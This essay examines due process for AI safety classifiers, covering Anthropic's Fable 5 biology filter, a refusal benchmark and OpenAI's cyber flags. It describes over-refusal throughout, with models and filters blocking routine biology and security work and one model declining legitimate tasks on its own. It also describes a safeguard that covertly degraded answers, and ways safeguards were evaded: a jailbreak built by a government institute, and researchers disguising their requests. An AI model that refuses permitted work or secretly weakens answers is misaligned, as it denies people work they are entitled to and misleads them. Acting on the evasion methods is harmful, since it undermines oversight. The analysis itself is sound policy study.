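# Due process for the categories that AI safety classifiers enforce

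## How AI safety filters sort requests, and what due process requires

A safety classifier is an automated model, usually smaller than the AI system it guards, that checks users' requests and the system's answers and flags content in restricted categories. Typical categories are cyberattack, violent extremism and dual-use biology, meaning work that can serve medicine or weapons. The developer's software may then refuse the request, pass it to a less capable model (a fallback) or report it to staff. The developer usually writes the categories, runs the classifier and receives the complaints.

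Governments were sorting people into contested categories long before AI filters existed. They list terrorist organisations, travellers who may not fly and companies with ties to foreign armies. A listed person or firm can lose money, work or the right to board a plane. American courts have developed a body of law, called procedural due process, on how officials must treat someone before and after such a decision. How far it offers a model for AI filters depends on how similar the two situations are.

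### A blocked biologist and a listed company

In September 2026 the molecular biologist Joshua Quick wrote a prompt asking for a research summary on saponin-DNase lysis, a way of preparing patients' samples for genetic sequencing. Saponin bursts the human cells and an enzyme digests the DNA they release, so most of the remaining DNA comes from microbes the patient carries. Quick and a colleague tried the prompt on several models, according to bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the company's older Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Quick scored the best answers at 85%, and one of them cost five cents.

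In January 2024 the US Secretary of Defense put Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, on a published list of "Chinese military companies". Being listed bars a firm from Defense Department contracts and several kinds of federal funding. Hesai sued. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), a federal appeals court held that the Secretary should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making the decision final.

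In Hesai's case, Congress wrote the category, the Secretary applied it, and the courts hear the objection. In Quick's case, Anthropic wrote the category, trained the classifier that applied it, and hears the objection itself. The company does consult others, but nobody outside it has the power to overrule it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules for a sister model, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, retrained the classifier and asked users for more feedback.

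The comparison has limits, because Quick lost one answer and could get a good one elsewhere within minutes, while Hesai lost standing with a whole government. The separation of powers also did not get Hesai a fast ruling. The company waited more than two years, and by then it had appeared on a new edition of the list.

### The layers that act on a request

Developers train most models to decline certain requests. The model generates these refusals the same way it generates any other answer, and there is no separate setting for adjusting one category.

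Classifiers sit outside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, compares them with refusal training on a sample of prompts from people the company had paid to try to break its safeguards. About 16% of these attacks succeeded against a model with no refusal training, and about 14% succeeded against one with it. Adding a classifier on incoming prompts cut the rate to 2%, and adding a second on outgoing answers cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because many attackers had reworded their questions so much that the meaning changed. These results explain why developers rely on classifiers for the most dangerous subjects. Classifiers also matter for fairness, because they come with a written definition and an adjustable cut-off that a reviewer could in principle examine.

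The usage policy is the developer's published set of rules on what customers may do with its models. It is written for people, and it may not draw the same lines as the classifier. Account enforcement covers the warnings, suspensions and bans that a developer imposes after concluding that someone has broken those rules. Its effects outlast a single request, so a mistake harms the user more.

Some developers also run trusted access programmes, which loosen the filters for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* points life scientists to one such programme and security teams to another.

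Users cannot always tell which layer has acted on their request, or whether any has. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with a hidden safeguard against helping to build rival frontier models. After complaints, it made the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff".

### From a written definition to a threshold

Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that lists restricted and permitted content. For chemical weapons, restricted content includes purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while permitted content includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open classifier built on the same principle, explains why the permitted list is needed: "A taxonomy labels data, it does not specify a decision boundary."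 A heading such as "chemical weapons" is enough to decide easy cases, but not whether a historian, a journalist or a compliance officer may ask about the subject. HaloGuard's developers therefore wrote such legitimate contexts into each rule before generating any data. Someone has to choose those contexts, and people in an overlooked profession start out at a disadvantage.

Developers then have to turn the rules into training examples. In Anthropic's method, a language model without refusal training writes thousands of requests and answers to fit the categories, and other software translates, paraphrases and disguises them to add variety. The labels therefore mostly reflect a model's interpretation of each rule, and if that interpretation is wrong, the classifier learns the mistake. Harmless requests that share vocabulary with harmful ones are the most likely to be misclassified. HaloGuard's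 training data deliberately includes generated benign examples that resemble harmful ones in topic and wording but differ in intent. Even so, the data may contain nothing similar to a particular specialised lab technique.

Training on these examples yields a classifier that produces a score. Anthropic's output classifier reads an answer as the model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each token t estimates the probability σ(z_t) that the complete answer will turn out harmful. Text that the user has already seen cannot be called back. The running score after T tokens is therefore the highest value so far:

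s(T) = max σ(z_t) over all t ≤ T, and the answer stops once s(T) > τ

where τ is the threshold. One spike is enough to end an otherwise innocent answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a successor from the same company, reduce this risk in a different kind of classifier by averaging the raw scores over a window of neighbouring tokens during training, so that one odd word does not condemn a whole text.

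The remaining choice is the threshold, τ. Lowering it catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent people. Sharma and colleagues searched for the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under fixed limits, such as at most half a percentage point of extra false positives on a public collection of multi-turn chatbot conversations. The search is mechanical, but setting the limits requires a judgement about how many innocent users it is acceptable to block, which facts about chemistry can't settle. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's models, describes the same trade-off with two thresholds, one for a first check that uses little compute and one for a second that uses more. The developers also count false positives separately for several kinds of harmless text, so they have to decide which kinds to count.

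These later steps can greatly change a category while its title stays the same. Anthropic's first prototype against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on its Claude.ai service. An improved version on the same subject refused about 1.74%, after the team lengthened the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and varied the training data more. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000, for their newer system, which passes all traffic through a screen that uses little compute and sends only suspicious traffic to a stronger classifier.

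A refusal rate of 0.05% is negligible for most users, but it is an average over everyone, and most people never ask about pathogens. If one exchange in a thousand concerned professional laboratory biology, a filter could refuse half of those exchanges and nothing else, and its overall rate would still be 0.05%. This example is hypothetical, but Sharma and colleagues found the rise in false positives more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic. The affected users may also find the filter hard to predict. According to bede.im, Claude Opus at one time refused to explain the textbook term "k-mer" (a short stretch of genetic sequence) in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

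### Two kinds of complaint

If a biology filter intervenes when someone asks an AI model to explain a blood test, that person can make a misclassification challenge, arguing that the request does not belong in the category, even if the category itself is fine. Anthropic accepts that its filter on Fable 5 made many such errors and says that the August 2026 retraining removed most of them.

A virologist in the same position has to argue instead that the restricted category is wrongly defined, because Anthropic deliberately includes virology, toxicology and molecular design in it and the filter worked as intended. This is a definition challenge, and winning it would change the outcome for every virologist. Deciding it takes evidence about weapons risk and the value of research, which no single request contains.

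American law treats making a rule and applying it very differently. In a 2023 zoning case that the Wisconsin Legislature summarises in its annotated state constitution, the state's supreme court held that people are entitled to an impartial decision-maker when officials apply a rule to them, but not when an elected body makes the rule. People who object to a general law have only the legislative process. This is tolerable where they can vote out the village board. Users of an AI model have no such vote, so the law's reason for giving so little process to people who challenge how a category is defined does not easily apply to them.

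In practice the two kinds of complaint can be hard to separate, as Quick's case shows. Quick is objecting to the definition if Anthropic's rules restrict methods for isolating microbial DNA, and to a classifier mistake if they do not. The notice that bede.im quotes from Opus 5.5 says only that stronger safeguards "can sometimes flag biology-research-adjacent work", which is consistent with either explanation.

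Anthropic's "safety margin" is a band of requests that the company considers very likely benign but blocks out of caution. A user whose request falls in this band can correctly complain that it was misclassified, because it lies outside the category as written. But a reviewer who agreed could allow that one request while the next identical one was still blocked, unless someone also moved the threshold or retrained the classifier. Individual complaints can still help show that the margin needs changing. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, on automated decisions in government, notes that challenges to single decisions can uncover systemic errors, and a cluster of upheld complaints from one profession would be good evidence that the margin is too wide.

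### What procedural due process requires

Edward J. Eberle writes in a history of due process that by 1868 it guaranteed notice, an opportunity to be heard and a neutral decision-maker when government moved against a person's life, liberty or property. Twentieth-century courts made explicit that government must also give reasons. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that before cutting off welfare payments, officials must explain why and let the recipient answer in person, and that they must then state the grounds and evidence for their decision.

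An Idaho case shows why reasons matter when software helps make a decision. The state used a statistical tool to set budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and by its own estimate the tool gave 15% of them too little. It refused to disclose how the tool worked, claiming trade secrecy. Rane (2025), in *Position: AI's Growing Due Process Problem*, recounts that the court in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) rejected this claim and found the state's notices inadequate because recipients could not tell why their budgets had shrunk, so they could not contest the cuts.

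Rane argues that large neural networks are incompatible with due process because even their makers cannot explain why they produce a given output. This seems too strong for safety classifiers. A reviewer can compare the blocked request with the written constitution and say which rule it falls under, if any, without knowing what happened inside the network. That would give a reason for keeping or lifting the block, though it would not explain what caused it. Lawfare makes a similar recommendation for public benefits, that the factors a program weighs should never replace the standard in the law. Under a corresponding rule for AI filters, the score could prompt a review, but the reviewer would decide the case by the written definition.

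The US constitutional guarantee binds governments, not companies.

Even where the guarantee applies, it does not always mean a hearing. The Supreme Court set out the test for how much process is due in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints. Officials had stopped a man's disability benefits on the strength of a questionnaire and medical reports, and Eldridge argued that they owed him a hearing first. Justice Powell, for the majority, weighed three factors:

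- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much additional safeguards would probably reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost. His interest was serious, since an appeal could take more than a year, but disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on poverty, and someone who won later would receive every missed payment. As for the risk of error, the benefits decision relied mostly on doctors' reports, which people can dispute adequately in writing, and the agency had already given Eldridge its reasons and a chance to reply. Hearings on demand would have been expensive, and the state would have had to keep paying ineligible people while they waited.

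The parties also disputed error rates, much as developers and users now do. Reviewers reversed 58.6% of the decisions that claimants had appealed to a hearing, but only 3.3% of all decisions. Powell treated both figures as relevant and neither as decisive, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision was wrong on the evidence then in the file. Powell also wrote that procedural rules should follow the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". For a filter, the result depends on which cases one counts, since a procedure that suits most chatbot users may serve working biologists badly.

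Eldridge challenged the procedure itself, and Powell thought it unrealistic to expect the agency to consider substantial changes to its review system at one claimant's request. Eldridge could take that challenge to court without first exhausting the agency's own appeals.

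## Claude Fable 5 and the blocking of biology questions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and deliberately blocked almost all biology questions to it. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, but has different filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5's filters covered certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). Flagged requests went instead to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

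By the next day users were complaining, and *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) collected several of their reports. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Another customer could not get help editing a security architect's résumé. Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported a fallback on the first turn of nearly every session, including one that consisted of the word "hello!". No biology category could cover a greeting, and Famulare said the model had not been given any files or tool results. Either the classifier malfunctioned or it reacted to something the user could not see, so the user could not know what to rephrase.

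Anthropic had warned that its safeguards would catch some harmless requests, and said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all the filters together. It also counts sessions, each of which can hold many requests, so it cannot be compared with the 0.05% of exchanges that Anthropic reported for Constitutional Classifiers++. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

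### Why Anthropic started with a broad category

Anthropic gave its reasons on 7 August, when it narrowed the filter. It had concluded from its own assessments that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find anywhere else.

Medicine and weapons work also overlap. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. People who want a weapon can therefore present their requests as ordinary research. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably run offensive biological and chemical programmes.

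A classifier that can tell such requests apart takes time to build, partly because it must also withstand jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic estimated that waiting for one would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. It released the model with a crude filter instead and accepted many false positives, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

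This seems a fairly strong argument about timing. A biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 in June was no worse off than under a delay, and people in other fields got the model sooner. Anthropic's premise that the danger is growing also has some outside support. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that scores on tests of biological capability rise clearly from one generation of models to the next, although added refusals have pushed some newer models below older ones. Rising scores do not establish how much Fable 5 in particular would help an attacker, and Anthropic relies on its own assessments for that.

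The argument applies only to the time needed to build a better filter. Professional biologists were still blocked after the better filter arrived, so their exclusion needs a different defence, that the answers they want would be dangerous if given to people who would misuse them and the filter cannot identify who is asking.

### How the August update redrew the category

The update came 59 days after launch. DIGIT reported that users temporarily lost access to the model during that period because of US export restrictions. Anthropic's staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution with comments from experts, taking particular care to describe benign uses in detail. They then retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised version and checked that it still generally caught harmful content and dual-use research.

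Anthropic's announcement places biology requests on a spectrum from clearly benign to clearly harmful. Dual-use work is next to the harmful end, and the safety margin is between dual-use work and the clearly benign requests. At launch, the classifier's boundary was so far toward the benign end that the whole margin was blocked. In August, Anthropic moved the boundary part of the way back toward the harmful end. Some of the margin is still blocked, and the company expects that to continue because no classifier follows the edge of a written category exactly.

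Questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework became much less likely to trigger a fallback, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The size of the improvement depends on the type of user. In August, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products. *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September launch page for the next version, gives the same figure for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. A virologist's fallbacks would count towards the first figure but not the second. The figures could both be right if almost all the fallbacks in June were triggered by everyday health questions, but then the virologist would have gained almost nothing. Anthropic gave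 no separate figure for professional users. It also did not publish how many harmful requests the narrower filter misses, so outsiders cannot judge whether the change reduced safety, or by how much.

The company chose the experts it consulted and did not name them. Its announcement illustrates the new rules with a few examples but does not include the text of the rules, so a toxicologist who wanted to dispute the wording would not have found it there.

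The fallback cost users less capability by then, because flagged biology requests now went to Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, that model answered biology and chemistry questions without a fallback of its own because Anthropic considered it less dangerous in those subjects. Anthropic relied on this arrangement later in August, when it offered 10,000 free or discounted seats to scientists worldwide and told biology and chemistry researchers that they would be limited to Opus-class models for now.

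### An outside test of biology refusals

In July 2026 the biology software company LatchBio and its partners released BioSecBench-Refusal, a benchmark of how well AI systems distinguish legitimate research from concealed danger. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that 14 subject experts wrote the 107 tasks. Sixty-one are routine analyses adapted from published papers. The other 46, the "red-team" tasks, are fictional scenarios that resemble real research but hide a biosecurity hazard. LatchBio ran all the tasks on 16 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

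The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine, legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks, which were disguised threats. Nearly all of them refused the routine tasks more often. Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest on both. The gap between the two refusal rates widened from biosafety level 1 to level 3, where higher levels mean stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. There were too few level 4 tasks to draw a conclusion.

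Most of these refusals came from the provider's filter, not the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model declined 4%.

LatchBio concludes that refusals follow the wording of a request and not the biology behind it. Its evidence includes the fact that the two refusal rates rose and fell together across configurations, with a correlation of 0.91. But the same pattern would also appear if some providers were stricter about all biology. The experts' wording of the tasks also contributed to the gap. Routine tasks were full of terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the writers of the red-team tasks avoided obvious warning words. A filter that reacts to such words was bound to do badly on this set. This is still a weakness, because an attacker can avoid the same words or put the hazard in a protein structure file, where a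 filter may miss it.

Refusing a routine task can be correct by the developer's own standard. Anthropic deliberately includes professional biology, such as published virology, in Fable's restricted category. The benchmark therefore counts both classifier errors and routine work that a broad definition blocks by design, and the share of each can't be determined without the developers' written rules. LatchBio's summary has no separate result for Fable 5, so the range of 7% to 74% describes the field in general.

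The benchmark's developers also asked the models to judge whether each task should be accepted, instead of telling them to carry it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok, xAI's model, correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the 46 red-team tasks, up from 13%, a gain of about three tasks at most. In one setup, GPT-5.5 also chose to refuse 20% of the routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter had already blocked. LatchBio calls the results preliminary because the filters left so few decisions to the models. The results suggest that this approach may help catch hidden threats, but they give biologists little reason to expect fewer refusals.

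### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic's stated policy was to tell users when Fable 5 diverted a question about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and Claburn reported that users received a notification. The notification may not have appeared everywhere, since Famulare described the switch in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as silent.

Anthropic had a different policy for people building advanced AI. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* traced it to page 13 of the system card, the safety document that accompanied the model. If a request seemed to be "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer worse without telling the user. According to the system card, the company could do this by altering the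 prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction with "steering vectors", or using a version with a small part of its parameters retrained. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Secretly weakening an answer does more damage than refusing without explanation. A user who sees a fallback can complain, rephrase or try a competitor's model, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may trust it or spend a week looking for the fault in their own code. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, one of many critics, called the policy "appalling".

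The day after launch, Anthropic reversed its decision to hide the safeguard. Willison (2026) reproduces the explanation the company posted to its developer account on Twitter. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and building a robust one takes time. A hidden safeguard could be aimed more narrowly, which let the company release the model quickly with "very few false positives". Anthropic now said that users should be able to see what safeguards exist and why.

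The original reasoning had two weaknesses. First, if the risk of probing justified secrecy, it would have justified hiding the biology filter before any other, since Anthropic considers misuse of biology potentially catastrophic. Yet the company had made that filter visible to users from the start. Second, the claim about false positives was hard to check. People who do not know that a safeguard has acted on their request cannot report its mistakes, so the company would have had to find them without users' help.

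From that week, flagged requests about AI development fell back visibly to Opus 4.8. Developers who use the model through its API, which lets their own software call it, would also receive a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives after the change, while the company refined the classifiers.

The restriction remained. Willison welcomed the notice but thought Anthropic should drop the whole category. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that the company limited everyone else's use of its best model for frontier AI research while keeping that use for itself. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, he proposed that the leading laboratory instead give up using its top model for frontier work and let everyone else have access. Anthropic argued that the restriction avoids speeding up the developers most willing to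 break its terms. That may be true, but the company has a commercial interest in this restriction that it lacks in biology, because blocking a rival developer may protect its lead, while blocking a virologist loses it business.

### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic handles professional biologists by checking the person instead of widening the public category. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved users Mythos-class models with safeguards meant for research and development, and also covers the Opus and Sonnet models. The company built the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August 2026. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so a virologist in Europe could not have used it, whatever their credentials. By November, when Mythos 5.2 was out, life-science researchers could apply through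 a general page, and Anthropic described those with access as vetted organisations.

Participants accept closer monitoring in return. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety checks. It is introducing a system that runs these checks on storage the customer controls. Until that system is available, eligible customers of the parallel cybersecurity programme can keep an existing arrangement under which Anthropic retains no data. The company mentions no such exemption for life scientists, some of whom handle patient records or unpublished drug data.

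Neither the Fable 5.1 launch page nor the Mythos 5.2 page gives the criteria for acceptance, explains how Anthropic and the government divide the decision, or describes what a refused applicant can do, including whether they can appeal. Refused applicants can still use the ordinary Opus models, subject to any limits on those models.

A separate Anthropic scheme, AI for Science, gives researchers free credits to use its models, and its rules are more explicit. Applications go through a biosecurity assessment, and the official rules state that "All judging decisions are final and binding." Anthropic's support site adds that the company cannot reply individually to unsuccessful applicants because there are too many. This is ordinary practice for a grant, and a rejected researcher can still buy the credits. It would be harder to defend for the verification programme, where rejected applicants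 cannot buy the blocked capability from Anthropic. A researcher rejected over a biosecurity concern would also have good reason to want to know, since the concern might rest on a misunderstanding.

Researchers can also get an exemption through funding. In a 2026 call for projects on rare diseases, Anthropic told applicants that work likely to trigger its biology classifiers might qualify for one. This makes sense because the company has already examined the project, but it favours researchers whose subject matches a funding call.

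OpenAI has a comparable programme for biology, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The programme is open to selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. A large institute can meet these conditions more easily than a small laboratory, and someone working alone may have no institution to apply through.

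### Researchers cut off on suspicion

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had closed the accounts of several researchers over possible weapons work. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, relaying a New York Times report, stresses that the company did not know whether any of them meant harm. One had asked for help drafting a grant proposal to genetically modify the chikungunya virus to study traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion. Scientists can have legitimate reasons for such work.

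Concealment was the deciding factor. One researcher used rented computers in the United States and an automatically generated account to reach Claude from a region that Anthropic does not serve. Other requests came through a platform used by many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The researchers also disguised the purpose of their work to avoid triggering the safeguards.

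Unlike the classifier, the company drew a conclusion about people from a pattern of behaviour, and those people lost their accounts. Looking at the pattern can reveal a dangerous project that someone has split into dozens of requests that each look harmless. Using the service from an excluded region may also be reason enough to close an account, whatever the person was working on.

Concealment, however, is weaker evidence of bad intent than it seems. When a filter blocks all professional virology, honest virologists have a motive to disguise their work, and so do scientists in countries that Anthropic excludes. Concealment would be stronger evidence if a qualified person who asked openly had a reasonable chance of getting an answer. Letting researchers respond could help distinguish honest ones from those with bad intent, since a real grant proposal usually has an institution and a funder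 that someone could contact. Tom's Guide does not mention whether Anthropic gave these researchers reasons or heard from them before it acted. A company that suspects weapons work may not want to reveal what it noticed, but it could still ask who is funding the project.

### Biology limits in Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and kept the division between a public model and one for vetted users. The company says safeguards block or limit its Fable models' performance in risky areas, and it names biology as one of two subjects in which a model this capable is dangerous. It directs life scientists to Mythos 5.2 through the verification programme. It does not list on that page which biology topics remain blocked.

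Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce Fable's performance. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to the tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. The 0.7-point gap is small, but the test covers science in general. The company reports a score only for Mythos 5.2 on designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, a common first step towards a drug.

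The same results suggest that the less capable models may not remain an alternative for biologists. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on the protein test, higher than the 79.1% of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted users. As these models improve, the reasons for restricting Mythos begin to apply to them too. This would explain why Opus 5.5 refused Joshua Quick's question about preparing samples when Opus 5 had answered it, and why a programme for vetted biologists needs to cover Opus and Sonnet. A scientist can therefore lose access to an answer because the model has become more capable, even if the question and the written category stay the same.

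Also in November, Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In June it faced much the same choice with Fable 5 and decided to release the model and repair the filter afterwards.

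## OpenAI's cybersecurity flags and verified access

OpenAI filters requests about cybersecurity, and users who trigger the filter often enough may have to prove their identity to keep full access. The company introduced this arrangement on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software largely on its own.

### Why the category is hard to draw

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the prompt "find vulnerabilities in my code". A developer might send it to fix the flaws, or an attacker might send it with someone else's code pasted in. The difference is whether the user owns the code or has the owner's permission, and the word "my" doesn't prove either. Companies also pay penetration testers to break into their systems, so a tester's prompts can be identical to a criminal's.

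OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) sorts such requests into three main groups:

- low-risk dual use, which has a legitimate or educational purpose but could plausibly support an attack;
- high-risk dual use, such as complex exploitation techniques, large-scale scanning or vulnerability research by an AI agent, as long as it involves no data theft, malware or damage;
- harmful actions, such as stealing credentials or destroying data on other people's systems without authorisation.

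OpenAI prohibits harmful actions but only restricts high-risk dual-use help, so a penetration tester can lose access to the best model without having broken any rule. A reviewer can often tell from the text how advanced a technique is, which helps to separate low risk from high. But the text rarely shows whether the user is authorised, and a human reviewer reading the same conversation would have the same difficulty as the classifier.

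OpenAI concedes that experts may disagree about edge cases even when they share these definitions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, replies that the worry should be whether the experts' labels miss dangerous requests, not whether the experts disagree. That is a fair point about security, but the disagreement also matters for users, who can hardly be expected to predict a boundary that the experts dispute.

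### The system OpenAI launched in February 2026

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability. A model at this level could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit serious vulnerabilities without help. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either, but the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. OpenAI could not rule out that level of capability, so it added safeguards as a precaution.

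Some of the safeguards come from training. OpenAI trained the model to answer low-risk requests in full, help with high-risk ones while leaving out the most dangerous information, and refuse harmful actions.

A separate monitor has two stages. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a second model reasons about the text and assigns it to a group, if any fits. Depending on the result, OpenAI's software may block the answer or send the user's requests to a less capable model, which in February was GPT-5.2.

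OpenAI tested the second stage on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The company's experts judged only 37.1% of the flagged user prompts and 24.1% of the flagged model answers to be high-risk or harmful, so most flags in this test were false positives. The proportion could be very different in everyday traffic, because the test left out easy cases, but security professionals probably send many borderline requests.

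The monitor also missed about 22% of the prompts it should have caught. OpenAI says it accepted more false positives to catch more dangerous requests. It acknowledges that false alarms also hurt security, because they give reviewers more to search through and can delay them in finding a real attacker.

Skilled attackers could get past the monitor. In about ten hours, the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote a single-message jailbreak that worked on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI responds that it may still catch people who succeed with a jailbreak, because it also watches accounts over time. It considers serious cyber risk easier to recognise in a sustained campaign than in a single action.

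Accounts therefore collect strikes, and experts review some of them. OpenAI may warn users, restrict their access to advanced cyber capabilities, suspend them or ban them. Users who frequently rely on high-risk dual-use help must verify their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber to keep that help. The programme covers work such as penetration testing and reverse-engineering malware.

### The wrongful flags of February

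A week after the launch, a subscriber noticed that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had become much slower during the afternoon and felt different. In *Ask HN* (2026), the subscriber reports turning on logging and finding that GPT-5.2 had answered instead of the model they had chosen. They later wrote that the switch had happened again, although they had verified their identity.

A fault in OpenAI's system that month mistakenly flagged some users for cyber abuse. The company appears to have fixed it, and affected users did not have to do anything to get the newer model back. The subscriber's log does not show whether the fault or the ordinary classifier caused the switch.

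OpenAI disclosed in the system card on launch day that it would send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, but it did not yet tell individual users when this happened to them. According to a message that appears to come from OpenAI, which a user pasted into the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, people could regain access by verifying their identity on a web page, and the company planned to add notices to its Codex products. For a while, users had to work out that they had been downgraded before they could look for the remedy. OpenAI was also asking anyone the fault had flagged to hand over identity documents because of its own mistake.

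By April, according to the blog guide *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request. OpenAI could reroute everything a user sent after repeated flags. The guide links to complaints from a developer flagged while tidying up a user interface and from another preparing a machine-learning model for a competition.

### Daybreak and the present rules

Security teams were also complaining, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI announced two tiers of trusted access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on 10 August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

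Blue loosens the filters on general-purpose models. OpenAI warns approved users on its help page that they may still encounter blocks and refusals, so Axios slightly overstated the change when it described Blue as access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level cyber guardrails. Red requires a separate approval and adds specialised models for testing whether an exploit works and for more advanced vulnerability research. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates "Critical", one level above High, needs its own additional approval.

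Individuals who want Blue need a paid plan, a physical security key and stricter login settings before they can start the identity check. If they fail the check, they may get another try, but support staff cannot overrule or explain the result.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out different rules for developers who build products on the company's models. OpenAI may temporarily cut off a developer's access if suspicious activity passes a threshold, which the document does not specify. The developer's software then receives the error code "cyber_policy". If the developer attaches an identifier to each of its users, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. OpenAI mentions no human review or warning in that case, although it affects more people.

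The page's only sentence on appeals directs developers to contact support if they think the restriction is wrong and need access back before "the 7-day period ends". OpenAI sets no deadline for its answer, so the restriction may end before it responds. A week is short compared with the year or more that Eldridge could have waited for a decision on his disability benefits, and it may justify a simpler procedure. But a company whose product depends on the model could lose customers in that time.

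In Codex, users may instead see a message that a request needs additional safety checks. After a run of requests that look risky, these checks can apply to everything sent from the account, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI says the message alone does not mean it has found a violation. Users can retry with a faster, weaker model, and OpenAI says this control will not switch models without telling the user. They can also mark an answer as wrongly handled, but doing so does not lift the checks on the account.

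### Proving who you are

These rules set out how a flagged user can prove their identity, but do not entitle the user to find out which request caused the flag.

sergeykomlev, in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, describes using Codex to build a tool that let a company's logged-in users and administrators export account records. About a day later, OpenAI sent a warning for "Cyber Abuse". The developer appealed and explained the whole project. The reply identified neither the prompt nor the rule, and the warning stood. A later reply on the forum called clearer explanations "useful feedback" and offered no timeline for them.

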